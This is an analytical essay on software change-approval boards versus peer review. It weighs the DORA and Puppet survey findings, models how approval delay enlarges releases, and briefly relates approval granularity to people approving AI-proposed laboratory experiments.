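# Change-approval boards in software delivery and what they show about approving AI-proposed experiments

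## Change-approval boards, peer review and the unit of approval

A change-approval board, also called a change advisory board (CAB), is a committee that decides whether a change to a running software system may go into live use. Its members sit outside the team that made the change and typically meet once a week. The usual alternative is peer review, in which another member of the same team reads and approves the change, with automated tests running alongside. Surveys of software teams have found that outside approval is associated with slower delivery and no clear drop in failures. This finding is also relevant when an AI system proposes laboratory experiments, because people must decide who approves them and how many to approve at a time.

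A change is one modification to a running system or its configuration, and a release is one or more changes that go live together. Several of the arguments about boards depend on this distinction.

### One change, two routes

Suppose a developer at Washington University in St. Louis wants to add a field to the course-registration page. *IT Technical Change Management*, the IT department's rulebook, describes how to get a change approved by the board. The developer files a request for change, a form that lists the system, the risk, the date, the expected outage, the number of customers affected, the steps, the test plan and the plan for undoing the change if something breaks. The board meets on Wednesdays from ten until noon, and the developer or a delegate must attend because absence is one of the grounds for refusal. Approval must be unanimous, though an executive director or the chief information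 officer can overrule a refusal. Once the change is approved, communications staff give the affected customers at least a week's notice. After the change is made at the scheduled time, testers check it, and the developer closes the request as either successful or a rollback, meaning a return to the last working version.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the weekly meeting and then for the week's notice to pass. A developer who finishes on Tuesday can present on Wednesday and go live the following Wednesday, eight days after finishing. One who finishes on Wednesday afternoon, after the meeting, waits fourteen days to release the same edit. A change that doesn't affect customers can go live a little sooner, in the week after the meeting. WashU IT accepts a missed board deadline as a reason for an "expedited" change, so the department evidently knows about the problem.

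*How and why we switched to continuous deployment on GOV.UK* (2021), an account by developers of the UK government's website, describes the other route. The developer makes the edit and asks a colleague to review it, normally through a pull request, which shows which lines would change in the shared code. Automated tests run as part of the review. Once the colleague approves, the software goes to Integration, a trial copy of the site, where more tests check the running application and the applications it communicates with. If those pass, it moves automatically to Staging, a second trial copy, for another round of tests, and then to live use. *Development pipeline*, a page in GOV.UK's developer manual, adds that the tests run again after the edit joins the shared code, since other people's edits may have arrived in the meantime. Developers don't wait for a meeting, so the human part of the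 delay is the time a colleague takes to read the edit, except during an occasional freeze, for instance around an election.

Many organisations use both change-approval boards and peer review. At Defra, the UK's environment department, a colleague reviews the code, the pipeline carries it through several trial environments, and the developer then has to raise a separate change request before it can go live. The University of Missouri System's *Change Management Policy* requires peer review before the weekly meeting and states that the meeting does not replace it. Treating boards and peer review as alternatives is therefore a simplification, and a team that reports external approval in a survey may also be doing peer review.

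### Where boards come from and what they are for

Change-approval boards became widespread because of ITIL, a framework of recommended practices for running IT services that began in the 1980s as guidance from the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency. *ITIL glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) defines the change advisory board as a group that supports "the assessment, prioritization, authorization and scheduling of changes", with members from every part of the IT provider, from the business and from suppliers. Under this definition the board helps someone else decide, but in practice many boards make the decision themselves. For example, Brigham Young University's rulebook, *Change Management*, gives the university's board final authority over medium- and high-risk changes.

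ITIL has since become less prescriptive. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) has no entry for the board. It has one for "change authority" instead, which can be a person or a group. *Change Enablement*, a summary from Metro State university, describes ITIL 4 as encouraging authorisation through peer review or automated testing. Critics who treat the weekly committee as an ITIL requirement are criticising an older practice, though one that is plainly still in use.

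Change-approval boards have three official purposes. The first is to reduce risk, on the theory that people who run the network, the databases and security will notice problems that the change's author cannot see. The second is to coordinate teams. At WashU IT, for example, when two changes clash, the board reschedules one of them. The third is to give auditors proof that the organisation separates duties.

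Separation of duties is the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report from a research programme that has surveyed software teams since 2014, gives the payment-card security standard PCI DSS as one source of the rule. Forsgren, Humble and Kim argue in *Accelerate* that two mechanisms can satisfy it without a committee. First, someone who had no part in writing the change reviews it and records their approval, just before or just after the author commits it (saves it to the shared record of the code). Second, changes can reach live use only through an automated pipeline, which logs what changed, which tests it passed and who approved it.

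This seems right, because the rule requires only that the author and approver be different people. A teammate may still not be independent enough to catch a colleague's mistake. The electronic version can be stricter in one respect. At cloud.gov, a hosting platform of the US government, the settings described in *Configuration management* cancel an approval whenever the author adds new code after the review, so the approval covers only code the reviewer could have read.

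Change-approval boards also have a less official purpose, which is to relieve engineers of responsibility. BYU tells its engineers that once the board approves a change, responsibility for the decision passes to the board. In the regulated organisation described in *Learning from Change* (2026), a study of predicting incidents from planned changes, the product owner must instead approve every change that goes live and accept responsibility for its quality and risks. An engineer might reasonably prefer BYU's arrangement whether or not it improves reliability.

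### Standard, normal, major and emergency changes

No board could review every change. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, reviewed over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019 and found an average of 35,000 per firm. That is about 670 a week, so a board that met for two hours a week would have roughly eleven seconds for each. Organisations therefore sort changes into types and send only some changes to the board.

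The FCA's definitions are typical. A standard change is low-risk and fairly common, follows a set procedure and is approved in advance. At WashU IT, standard changes include updating virus signatures and setting up new computers for a department. A normal change must go through the full process. A major change carries high risk or high impact and usually needs approval from both management and the board; Metro State's *Change Management* treats it as the top grade of normal change, above "minor" and "significant". An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage, and follows a shortened process. Nearly 68,000 changes in the FCA's sample were major, under 7% of the total.

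The label determines how much scrutiny a change gets, and the person who wants the change often supplies the information behind it. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on change risk in financial institutions, argues that the usual self-reported questionnaire rewards people who know how to keep the score low, and that many major incidents began as changes rated low-risk. The paper proposes a machine-learning replacement, so its criticism of the questionnaire may be overstated. But the incentive to keep the score low is plausible when a low score means skipping the board.

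### The four delivery measures

To compare ways of approving changes, researchers need some measure of how well a team delivers software. DORA used four in 2019:

- Lead time is the time from committing code to running it successfully in live use.
- Deployment frequency is how often the organisation releases to live use.
- Time to restore service is how long recovery takes after an outage or a defect that affects users.
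- Change fail rate is the share of releases that degrade service and need a fix or a reversal.

DORA groups lead time and deployment frequency as throughput, and restore time and fail rate as stability. It measures all four with survey questions, and the wording of those questions affects any comparison of boards with peer review.

Lead time starts at the commit, so it includes the whole wait for a board but excludes any review that happens while two developers write the code together. This biases the comparison against boards, though probably only by hours, while the wait for a board runs to days.

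The fail rate depends on what counts as a change. The 2019 question asked about the percentage of "changes to production or released to users", which one respondent could read as single edits and another as whole releases. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) defines the rate by deployments, so each release counts once. If one of ten edits breaks the service, a team that releases all ten together therefore has one failure out of one, while a team that releases them separately has one out of ten.

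Until 2023, as Harvey explains, restore time did not distinguish failures caused by a change from those no approver could have prevented, such as a data-centre outage. DORA then narrowed the measure to recovery from failed deployments and renamed it. In 2024 the researchers added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned work to fix bugs. The older definitions apply to the 2019 results on boards.

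### Who approves, how much and when

DORA called a process "heavyweight" if an external body, such as a board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. The term combines three choices that an organisation can make separately: who approves, how much one approval covers, and when approval happens. The second is the unit of approval, and its size is the approval granularity. Existing rules combine these choices in different ways.

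| Arrangement | Who approves | What one approval covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal change, WashU IT | The board, unanimously | One request | Before live use, at a weekly meeting |
| Low-risk normal change, BYU | A service manager | One request | Before live use, with two business days' notice |
| Emergency change, BYU | An emergency board | One request | After live use |
| Standard change, University of Missouri System | The board and an executive group | All later changes of that kind | Once, in advance |
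| Peer review, Forsgren and colleagues | A colleague who did not write the change | One commit | Just before or just after the commit |

BYU's emergency rule keeps the board but has it decide after the change is made. Missouri's standard changes also keep the board, and they enlarge the unit of approval so that one decision covers changes nobody has requested yet. The UK Department for Education's *Continuous delivery* goes further by applying approval to the delivery process as a whole, while colleagues review the individual changes that pass through it.

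On the board route, outsiders approve the registration-page edit a week or more before it goes live, as part of a request that may contain other edits (WashU IT's list of required items doesn't limit how many). On the peer route, a teammate approves that one edit soon after the developer writes it. The routes differ in approver, unit and timing, and the peer route also includes automated tests. DORA's "lightweight" category adds another difference, because it also covered whether people clearly understood the process. If teams on the peer route deliver better, the comparison cannot show that smaller approvals are the reason.

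A clean test of granularity would vary only the number of edits approved at once. The same colleague would review at the same point in the work, with the same tests, approving one edit at a time in some weeks and ten together in others. Heavyweight and lightweight processes differ in several ways at once, so anyone applying evidence from that comparison elsewhere has to ask which of those differences carry over.

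A laboratory where an AI system proposes experiments has the same three choices. It can approve each experiment separately, much as a colleague approves a single pull request. It can approve a batch, which is a fixed list of experiments that a person can read before any of them run. Or it can approve a campaign, a series of experiments towards one goal in which earlier results help choose later ones. Most of a campaign's experiments have not been chosen when the approver signs, so the approver is judging the goal, the limits and the system's way of choosing. For any of the three, the approver could be the chemist at the next bench or a safety committee, and could sign before the first run or after the first results. A laboratory that followed the software advice and replaced its committee with a colleague would change the approver and perhaps the timing, but it would still have to decide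 whether that colleague approves one experiment at a time or two hundred at once.

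## What the delivery surveys found about external approval

Most of the survey evidence against change-approval boards comes from a small group of people. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim worked on a 2014 survey of software teams and then wrote *Accelerate* (2018). Forsgren and Humble later wrote DORA's 2019 report with two others. Puppet, which sells IT automation software, published a separate survey in 2020, and two of the people who wrote it had also worked on the 2014 one. The researchers each time asked people how their organisation approves changes and how well it delivers software, then looked for associations between the answers. External approval was consistently associated with slower delivery. There is less evidence about whether it affects failures, and some of that evidence is contradictory.

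### The 2014, 2018 and 2019 results

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries, nearly all from people who build or run software. DevOps is a movement to get developers and the people who operate their software to work together and release often. People chose whether to answer, and the report says the sample was not truly random. Sixteen per cent of respondents worked in a dedicated DevOps department.

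The researchers combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time into a score they called IT performance. Teams that needed external approval scored lower, and teams that relied on peer review scored higher. The difference came from speed, since external approval was associated with much lower throughput but had no effect on restore times. It also had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Humble's blog post *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014) gives the same summary. Neither text gives a coefficient, so readers can't check the size of these effects.

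Forsgren and colleagues returned to external approval in *Accelerate*. According to *Chapter 15*, a set of study notes on the book's data, they had more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations, covering 2014 to 2017. External approval was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent deployments and slower recovery, but not with change fail rate. They concluded that it is worse than having no approval process at all. That follows if a board delays changes without preventing failures, so the conclusion depends heavily on the fail-rate result.

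The 2019 survey was much smaller, with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA used one set of questions to identify heavyweight, external approval processes and another to identify clear ones. Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate and found no evidence that it was.

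A team can't use the 1.8 figure to predict what would happen if it dropped its board, because a board can also run a clear process. DORA advises organisations that still have one to explain it better. The measure of a clear process also overlaps with the outcome. DORA defines a clear process as one where people feel confident of getting changes approved "in a timely manner". Teams in the elite group typically go from commit to live use in under a day, so it would be surprising if they lacked that confidence.

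### What counts as a low performer

DORA identified low performers by cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar answers, rather than by a fixed threshold. The analysis used all four delivery measures together. Two of them measure speed directly, and restore time partly measures it too. The 2019 groups were as follows.

| Group | Share of respondents | Deployment frequency | Lead time | Time to restore | Median change fail rate |
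|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 20% | Several times a day | Under a day | Under an hour | 0–15% |
| High | 23% | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Medium | 44% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Low | 12% | Monthly to six-monthly | One to six months | A week to a month | 46–60% |

A board can therefore push a team towards the low group just by slowing it down, even if it causes no failures. But a weekly meeting isn't slow enough to do this alone. The board route at WashU IT takes eight to fourteen days, which would fit the medium group. A team's lead time would exceed a month only if something else added to the delay, such as a release schedule built around the board or a generally slow organisation.

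The low group also reports far more failures, so the 2.6 ratio isn't only about speed. Because low performers do badly on every measure, we can't tell from the ratio which measures external approval is related to.

Most respondents with a heavyweight external approval process were not low performers, even though they were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers as those without one. DORA doesn't give the two percentages behind this ratio, but the size of the low group limits what they can be. If 12% of all respondents were low performers, the share was at most 12% among those without a heavyweight process, and therefore at most about 31% among those with one. If half of all respondents had a heavyweight process, the two shares would be about 7% and 17%. The comparison rests on roughly 120 low performers.

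The same assumption allows a rough estimate of how many extra failures the ratio could imply. DORA uses the midpoints of the answer bands, which are 53% for the low group and 7.5% for the elite. If every group except the low one had a fail rate of 7.5%, respondents with external approval would average about 15% and the others between 10% and 11%. That would be evidence of harm, and DORA's executive summary claims that heavyweight approval damages stability as well as speed. However, the calculation assumes that boards make no difference within each group. They might, for instance, prevent some failures among the roughly 87% of teams outside the low group.

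The link from change approvals to delivery performance is one of the statistically weaker ones in DORA's model. It reached only p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong less than once in twenty tries. Most of the model's links between practices and outcomes reached p < 0.001, or less than once in a thousand. The earlier surveys had found an association in the same direction, though, so the result is probably not due to chance.

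### Why the surveys could miss a fall in failures

The 2014 researchers planned to include change fail rate in their performance score but dropped it because it did not correlate significantly with deployment frequency, lead time or restore time. They then found that it did not correlate with any specific practice either, not even version control or automated testing, which were both associated with better delivery in other respects.

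This matters a lot for the finding about boards. Few engineers would conclude from the 2014 data that automated tests prevent no failures. They would suspect the measure. If the survey couldn't pick up the benefit of testing, its failure to pick up a benefit from boards says little about boards in particular. (Somewhat confusingly, Puppet Labs also reports that high performers had half the fail rate of everyone else. Both statements can be true if only the top group differs, but the report doesn't explain how they fit together.)

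The survey's coarse answer bands are another reason for doubt. On the 2019 scale, the lowest band for change fail rate runs from 0 to 15%, and the median respondent in three of the four groups chose it. If a board cut a team's fail rate from 12% to 6%, the team's answer would stay the same. The survey could detect a large drop from a 50% fail rate, but it would miss most improvements among teams that were already fairly reliable.

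Fail rate also ignores how severe each failure is. A page that loads badly for ten minutes and a leak of customer records each count as one failed release. A board that prevented one disaster every few years might well be worth having, but it would barely change the fail rate.

### Contradictions between the reports

In the 2014 report, external approval had no effect on restore times, but in *Accelerate* it was associated with slower recovery. The book covers more years and more than twice as many responses, so the larger dataset could have made a weak association detectable, or the association could have come from the later samples. Effect sizes would help settle this, but neither account gives them.

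The 2019 report is harder to interpret where it describes earlier research as showing that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that heavyweight approval was associated with fewer failures, which contradicts the surrounding paragraph. The footnote cites the 2014 report, which found a negligible effect.

The most likely explanation is the scoring. In DORA's 2019 charts a higher score is always better, so a fail rate of 0–15% scores six and a rate above 75% scores one. On that scale, a negative correlation with "change fail rate" means more failures. *Accelerate* has the same quirk. It reports a negative correlation between external approval and lead time, which taken literally would mean that boards shorten lead time. But reading the sentence this way replaces one contradiction with another, because the 2014 report didn't find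 that boards increased failures either.

DORA claims that approval boards increase failures. It proposed that extra approvals slow the process, which leads to larger, less frequent releases and so to higher failure rates, and it reports that the 2019 data supported this. That is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of a benefit, but people who quote the report often treat the two as the same.

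### Puppet's four kinds of firm

Peer review and automated tests are usually used together. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, which had 2,415 respondents, helps distinguish the two because it measured approval and automation separately. "Orthodox" approval meant approval by a committee, sign-off from several levels of management, fixed windows for changes, and a rule that the person requesting a change can't implement it. "Adaptive" approval meant, among other things, that the team making a change could approve it.

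Puppet sorted the firms into four clusters and rated how effective each firm's change management was.

| Cluster | Orthodox approval | Automation | Firms rated highly effective | Firms rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | 32% | 8% |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | 20% | 13% |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | 11% | 31% |
| Operationally mature | High | High | 3% | 38% |

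Among highly automated firms, 32% of those with little orthodox approval were highly effective, compared with 3% of those with a lot of it. Among firms with little automation, the figures were 20% and 11%. Firms with more orthodox approval therefore had worse ratings at both levels of automation, which is some evidence that missing tests don't fully explain the difference.

The effectiveness rating is partly circular. It combines implementation success (fail rate and deployment frequency), efficiency, and respondents' opinions of their own process. A firm counted as efficient if, among other things, its changes needed only one approval and its mandatory wait was under two weeks. A firm that requires sign-off from several levels of management fails the one-approval criterion by definition. The same problem affects Puppet's most striking result, that firms with high orthodox approval were nine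 times as likely to be inefficient (83% against 9%). That gap comes partly from real waiting and paperwork and partly from how efficiency was defined.

Implementation success is a less circular measure, though it still favors firms that deploy often. Engineering-driven firms did best on it, and both clusters with high orthodox approval did poorly. Puppet says that operationally mature firms had a lower change success rate as well as slower delivery, which is evidence against boards. But respondents from those firms also said that rubber-stamping was common and that teams regularly bypassed the process, so the results show little about what careful review would achieve.

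Puppet also compared the firms in each cluster that had gone furthest in adopting DevOps practices. Among these, 45% of engineering-driven firms could deploy on demand, against 35% of governance-focused firms and 8% of operationally mature ones. The gap in recovery was much smaller, with 77% of engineering-driven firms and 68% of each of the other groups able to restore service within a day. The operationally mature firms were the quickest to fix critical security holes. Three-quarters could do it within a day, compared with 60% of engineering-driven firms. Heavy approval evidently doesn't stop a firm from acting quickly when it badly wants to. But these firms were selected for their DevOps adoption, so the comparison can't show whether this holds for the average firm.

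### Riskier systems and larger firms

A firm that runs payments or hospital records has more reason to want an approval board than a firm that runs a recipe site, and its changes may also be more likely to go wrong. If so, a survey that compares firms with and without boards will make boards look worse than they are.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 firms have risky systems, where 20% of releases would fail without a board, and 100 have safer systems, where 10% would. Of these, 80 of the risky firms and 20 of the safer ones have boards. If the boards did nothing, firms with boards would average 18% failures and firms without would average 12%. If each board instead prevented a third of failures, firms with boards would also average 12%, and the survey would show no correlation between boards and failures.

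That example assumes a strong link between risk and having a board. If only 60 of the risky firms and 40 of the safer ones had boards, the average failure rates before any effect of the boards would be 16% for firms with boards and 14% for those without. Boards that prevented one failure in eight would then make the two rates equal, and the survey would find no difference. So confounding by risk could easily conceal a modest benefit, but it would have to be severe to conceal a large one.

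Puppet's explanations suggest that the problem is real. It supposes that the most advanced operationally mature firms tolerate less risk because many customers depend on them, and it lists customer risk tolerance and regulation among the obstacles that operationally mature firms named. The governance-focused firms were often in finance and healthcare. Firm size is another confounder. Puppet found that as headcount rises, orthodox approval becomes more common and implementation success falls, while automation stays flat. The firms with the least process were mostly small, which also weakens the claim in *Accelerate* that a board is worse than no process, because a twelve-person company can manage without formal approval for reasons that don't apply to a bank.

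The 2019 survey partly deals with the possibility that risk was driving the results. DORA controlled for industry and for whether a firm had 5,000 or more employees. It found that large firms did worse and that industry made no significant difference, except that retailers did better. If risk were the cause, one might expect finance and healthcare to stand out, and they didn't, which counts in DORA's favour. But only about 120 respondents worked in financial services and about 50 in healthcare. Industry is also a crude stand-in for risk, because a bank's payment system and its careers page carry different risks but belong to the same industry.

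Failures may also lead firms to set up boards. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, and it warns that this makes things worse. The warning may be right, but if failures lead to boards, firms with boards will report more failures even when the boards help. A survey taken at a single moment can't show which came first.

These problems do little to weaken the finding that external approval slows delivery. The surveys could exaggerate the effect, because teams with risky systems may be slower anyway. But we don't need survey evidence to know that waiting for a board meeting delays a release.

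### Objections to the method, and the replies

Warne (2019), in *Book review*, liked *Accelerate* but could not tell whether its method established causation or only correlation. The method, which the researchers call inferential predictive analysis, starts with a theory and tests whether the data fit it. This guards against searching hundreds of correlations for an interesting one, but it doesn't rule out other theories that would fit the same data, so it establishes only correlation. DORA nevertheless tells readers of its report that they can take an arrow in its model to mean "drives" or "impacts".

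Keunwoo Lee is harsher in *A review of Accelerate*. He thinks the authors' approach is inadequate to show that they have scientifically validated a set of practices, and that their statistical language is sloppy enough to suggest deeper problems. The confusion over negative correlations is the kind of problem that would worry him. Yet he thinks most of the book's high-level recommendations are fine, so he mainly objects to how much the authors claim to have proved.

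An article on HackerNoon further objects that DORA doesn't publish its raw data and that its successive backers, Puppet and Google Cloud, both gain when developers deploy more often. It adds that respondents who feel good about their workplace may give flattering answers to every question, which creates correlations between unrelated things. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* illustrates this with an imagined survey that asks people whether they are smart and whether they exercise often. People with a high opinion of themselves say yes to both.

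The last objection seems the most serious for external approval. Someone who resents the weekly board could easily remember lead times as longer and outages as worse than they were. In Puppet's results, the operationally mature firms had the highest opinion of their own process even though they reported the lowest success and efficiency. Puppet suggests that people who put a lot of effort into a process tend to believe it works. That is plausible, but the same people reported the failure rates, which Puppet treats as evidence of how the firms really perform. Security staff also made up 37% of the operationally mature cluster and 5% of the engineering-driven one, so part of the difference between the clusters could come from who was answering.

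One of DORA's outcome measures, change fail rate, doesn't measure speed, so HackerNoon goes too far in saying that the measures are entirely about speed. Its argument about what they leave out is better. In the author's own polling, the public cared most about data security, accurate data and preventing serious bugs. Boards exist partly to ensure these things, and none of the four measures tracks them directly.

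The researchers defend their use of surveys in an article for TechBeacon, explaining that they write the questions carefully and then test statistically whether each one captures what they intended. *Chapter 14*, from the same study notes on *Accelerate*, argues that nobody could collect comparable system logs from 2,000 organisations with different tools, and that logs contain nothing about culture or burnout. DORA has also published the questions behind its 2024 report in *Survey Questions*, which answers part of the complaint about secrecy, though the questions can't replace the data.

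These are good reasons to run a survey, but they answer only some of the criticism. The statistical tests check whether questions about the same idea receive consistent answers. They can't check those answers against deployment logs, so a person who is consistently wrong still passes. Logs from even a few dozen firms could show whether the answers about fail rate and lead time are accurate.

Deutsche Bank has made a limited check of this sort. In Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the bank's Toby Weston describes running the DORA survey across its engineering teams. An earlier analysis of the bank's code had suggested that teams were taking too long to merge their work, and the survey answers were consistent with this. That is encouraging, although it concerns merging and not approval. Weston also worried about a bias in the other direction, in which experienced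 teams judge themselves more harshly than beginners do. If teams without boards are generally more experienced, the surveys may understate their advantage.

Sampling is a separate problem. In 2019, DORA recruited respondents through social media and its own and its sponsors' contact lists, and asked them to pass the survey on. It accepts that the sample probably covers only organisations familiar with DevOps. It still quotes a 3% margin of error, which is roughly right for a random sample of 1,000 people but doesn't mean much for a sample recruited this way. The researchers had also been telling this audience for five years that approval boards don't work, and some respondents had presumably read that claim.

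Many readers have trusted the authors in place of the missing data. Fowler (2018) recalls in *My Foreword to Accelerate* that confident claims like those in the 2014 report usually make him throw a document away, but he hesitated over this one. He also mentions that Humble was a colleague.

### Measurements since 2019

DORA does not appear to have published a newer result on external approval. In June 2026, its guidance page on the subject still relied on the 2019 report, repeating the finding of no evidence that external approval is associated with lower fail rates and the claim about larger releases. DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2022) has chapters on cloud computing, reliability, technical practices, culture and software supply chain security, but none on change approval. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, also cites the 2019 report for the 2.6 figure in his part of the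 Team Topologies article, where he says that DORA's research "consistently shows" the harm done by formal approval.

A repeat would now be hard to compare with the original, because DORA has since changed its clusters and, as Weston notes, dropped the elite category. The other evidence that article cites against boards is the FCA's study, which used firms' own change records rather than a survey. The 2.6 figure comes from the answers of fewer than 1,000 volunteers in 2019, about 120 of whom were low performers.

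## How approval delay leads to larger releases

DORA's explanation is that approval boards could increase failures by making releases larger. A board meets at intervals, so finished changes wait for it. Each approval also takes a fixed amount of work, however many changes it covers, so teams save effort by putting several changes into one request and releasing them together. The larger releases then fail more often. Simple arithmetic is enough to check most of this explanation, but the last step needs more care, because a release with more changes will fail more often even if each change is as good as before.

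### Waiting for the board

If a team finishes ten changes a day at an even pace and its board meets once a week, changes wait up to seven days for approval, and 3.5 days on average.

Little's law relates this delay to the number of changes waiting: L = λW, where L is the average number waiting, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive each day and W is the average wait in days. With 10 arrivals a day and an average wait of 3.5 days, an average of 35 changes are waiting. This is because 1,000 changes arrive over 100 days and wait a total of 3,500 days, which averages to 35 changes waiting each day. The law holds for any queue that doesn't keep growing, even if changes arrive in bursts.

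If every change also required the week's notice that WashU IT gives its customers, the average wait would be 10.5 days, and 105 finished changes would be waiting at any time.

Approval delay leads to larger releases only if handling changes together takes less effort than handling them separately. Even if 70 changes are waiting, the board could approve them as separate requests on Wednesday, and the team could then release them one by one.

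### The cheapest batch

Let K be the cost of getting one approval and h the cost of holding one finished change for a day. K includes the work of filling in the form, attending the meeting and notifying customers. The holding cost includes the benefit users miss while they wait and the work of reconciling the change with edits colleagues make in the meantime.

A team that releases q changes at a time needs λ/q approvals a day, which cost Kλ/q. Its pile grows from nothing to q and then empties, so on average q/2 changes are waiting, at a cost of hq/2 a day. The total is

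Daily cost = Kλ/q + hq/2

The first term falls as batches grow and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so −Kλ/q² + h/2 = 0, which gives

q* = √(2Kλ/h)

If a team produces ten changes a day and each waiting change costs $20 a day, the cheapest batch size depends on the cost of an approval. At $400 per approval, the cheapest batch is 20 changes, and the team spends $200 a day on approvals and $200 on waiting. At $4 per approval, the cheapest batch is 2 changes, and the daily total falls to $40.

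K covers only the costs that don't depend on batch size. A reviewer who reads every edit takes roughly twice as long to read twice as many edits, so careful reading gives a team no reason to bundle them. In this model, an approval process could be very thorough without producing large releases, as long as the form and the meeting take little time.

A fixed schedule can also force a team to release in larger batches than the cost of the paperwork would justify. With K at $400, this team's costs are lowest, at $400 a day, when it releases every two days. If it has to release a week's 70 changes together, its costs rise to about $757 a day.

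The formula assumes that the team counts all the costs of waiting, but customers bear some of them. If the team counted only $5 of the $20, it would choose batches of 40. The formula also leaves out any harm that large releases do, which would favour smaller batches. Reducing the batch size is fairly cheap, since halving it from 20 to 10 raises the daily cost from $400 to $500.

Facebook's records are consistent with this reasoning. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how Facebook's developers could put a change into the weekly release, which was the default, or request the next daily one. At first they used the two about equally, but requests for the weekly release then declined, even as the number of developers grew quickly. Developers mostly chose the faster release when it took little extra effort.

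### Failures per release and failures per change

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others. A release of q changes works only if all of them work, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.98^q. That is 33% for a release of 20 and about 4% for a release of 2. The table shows what happens to 1,000 changes under each policy.

| | Releases of 20 | Releases of 2 |
|---|---|---|
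| Number of releases | 50 | 500 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 20 |
| Failed releases | About 17 | About 20 |
| Change fail rate | 33% | 4% |
| Chance that a sound change shares a release with a faulty one | 32% | 2% |

A team that moved from releases of 2 changes to releases of 20 would have eight times the change fail rate, even with the same number of faulty changes. It would have slightly fewer failed releases, because two faulty changes sometimes end up in the same release.

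This effect is large enough to produce the whole gap between DORA's best and worst groups in 2019. With the same 2% chance per change, releases of about 4 changes would fail 7.5% of the time and releases of about 37 would fail 53% of the time. Those are the midpoints of the answers for elite and low performers. Elite performers also released far more often, so a ninefold difference in release size is easy to believe. The low performers may well have written worse changes too, but we can't tell from the fail rates. (Respondents who took the 2019 question to be about single edits would have avoided the problem, and nobody knows how many did.)

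Real changes aren't fully independent. Ten edits to the same feature may all depend on one wrong assumption and fail together, so large releases can fail less often than the formula predicts. Still, a team that wants to know whether its work is getting worse should count failures per change.

The distinction matters because managers respond to the fail rate. DORA warns that adding approvals after failures creates a "vicious cycle". That cycle could continue even if large releases did no harm. Managers would add a board, see the fail rate rise because each release now contained more changes, and conclude that they needed more approvals.

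At OANDA, a currency-trading firm, Savor and colleagues saw how such a cycle can start. After a failure cost the firm a significant amount of money within seconds, senior managers wanted a more complicated approvals process and a separate testing team. A review then found that the automated tests had caught the bug, but people had ignored the results because the tests gave so many false alarms. The engineers persuaded management to improve the tests instead.

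### What large releases make worse

Large releases do make clashes between changes harder to deal with, but one of the usual arguments against them overstates the problem. The argument is based on the number of pairs of changes that might clash, which is 190 in a release of 20 changes and one in a release of 2. Savor and colleagues give the example of two updates that need opposite settings of the same parameter, which neither team may have noticed. Releasing these updates separately doesn't prevent the clash, because both still end up in the running system. But the first update is already live when the second developer tests against it, so the problem is more likely to be noticed before release. If nobody notices it, the system breaks just after a release of only one or two changes.

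The cause of a fault is easier to find in a smaller release. If a release contains 20 changes, an engineer can remove half of them, see whether the fault remains, and repeat, which takes four or five rounds. With 2 changes, it takes one round. This method fails if two changes cause the fault only in combination, because each half works once the pair is separated. And if the release waited weeks for approval, the developers may have forgotten how the code works.

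Reversing a larger release also does more harm. If a team undoes every failed release completely, the chance that it withdraws a given sound change because of somebody else's mistake is 32% with releases of 20 changes and 2% with releases of 2 (last row of the table). A withdrawn change might be a security fix, or something customers have already started to use. The team therefore has a reason to leave the release running and try to patch it, which may prolong the outage.

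### Evidence from Firefox, Facebook and OANDA

DORA reported that its 2019 data supported the claim that approvals lead to larger releases and so to more failures, but it gave no figure for release size or for the strength of the association. It measured failures by the change fail rate, so the arithmetic above could have produced some or all of the result.

Firefox is a better test because its release schedule changed while much else stayed the same. Major versions came out about once a year until March 2011 and about every six weeks afterwards. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared crash reports and the bugs linked to them for versions from 2010 and 2011 in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* They divided each version's bug count by the length of its release cycle so that a version wouldn't look worse just because it was in use longer. This also removes most of the schedule's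 effect on the number of bugs per release.

After this correction, Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of post-release bugs (p = 0.3) or daily crashes (p = 0.73). This is roughly what we would expect if smaller releases didn't affect the quality of each change. Developers fixed bugs much faster under the new schedule, with a median of 6 days instead of 16, which fits the argument about diagnosis. But they fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, and Firefox ran for a shorter time before crashing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the earlier crashes came from weaker quality control or from one or two unusually bad bugs.

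Mozilla, which makes Firefox, claimed at the time that "small, frequent releases improve quality". The study doesn't support this, but it covers only seven major versions and could easily have missed a real difference.

In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) discussed the results with Mozilla's staff. They found that developers were pushing harder bugs into later releases, so fixes were faster partly because the bugs being fixed were easier. They also suggest that the earlier crashes may come from the extra work of combining changes from different branches of the code, which is a drawback of releasing often. More developers worked on each rapid version, and their changes touched more files, although some of these trends were unrelated to the new schedule. Each version still spent at least eighteen weeks in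 testing before it reached the public. Firefox therefore made its releases much smaller but kept a long wait, so its experience is better evidence about batching than about the delay a board causes.

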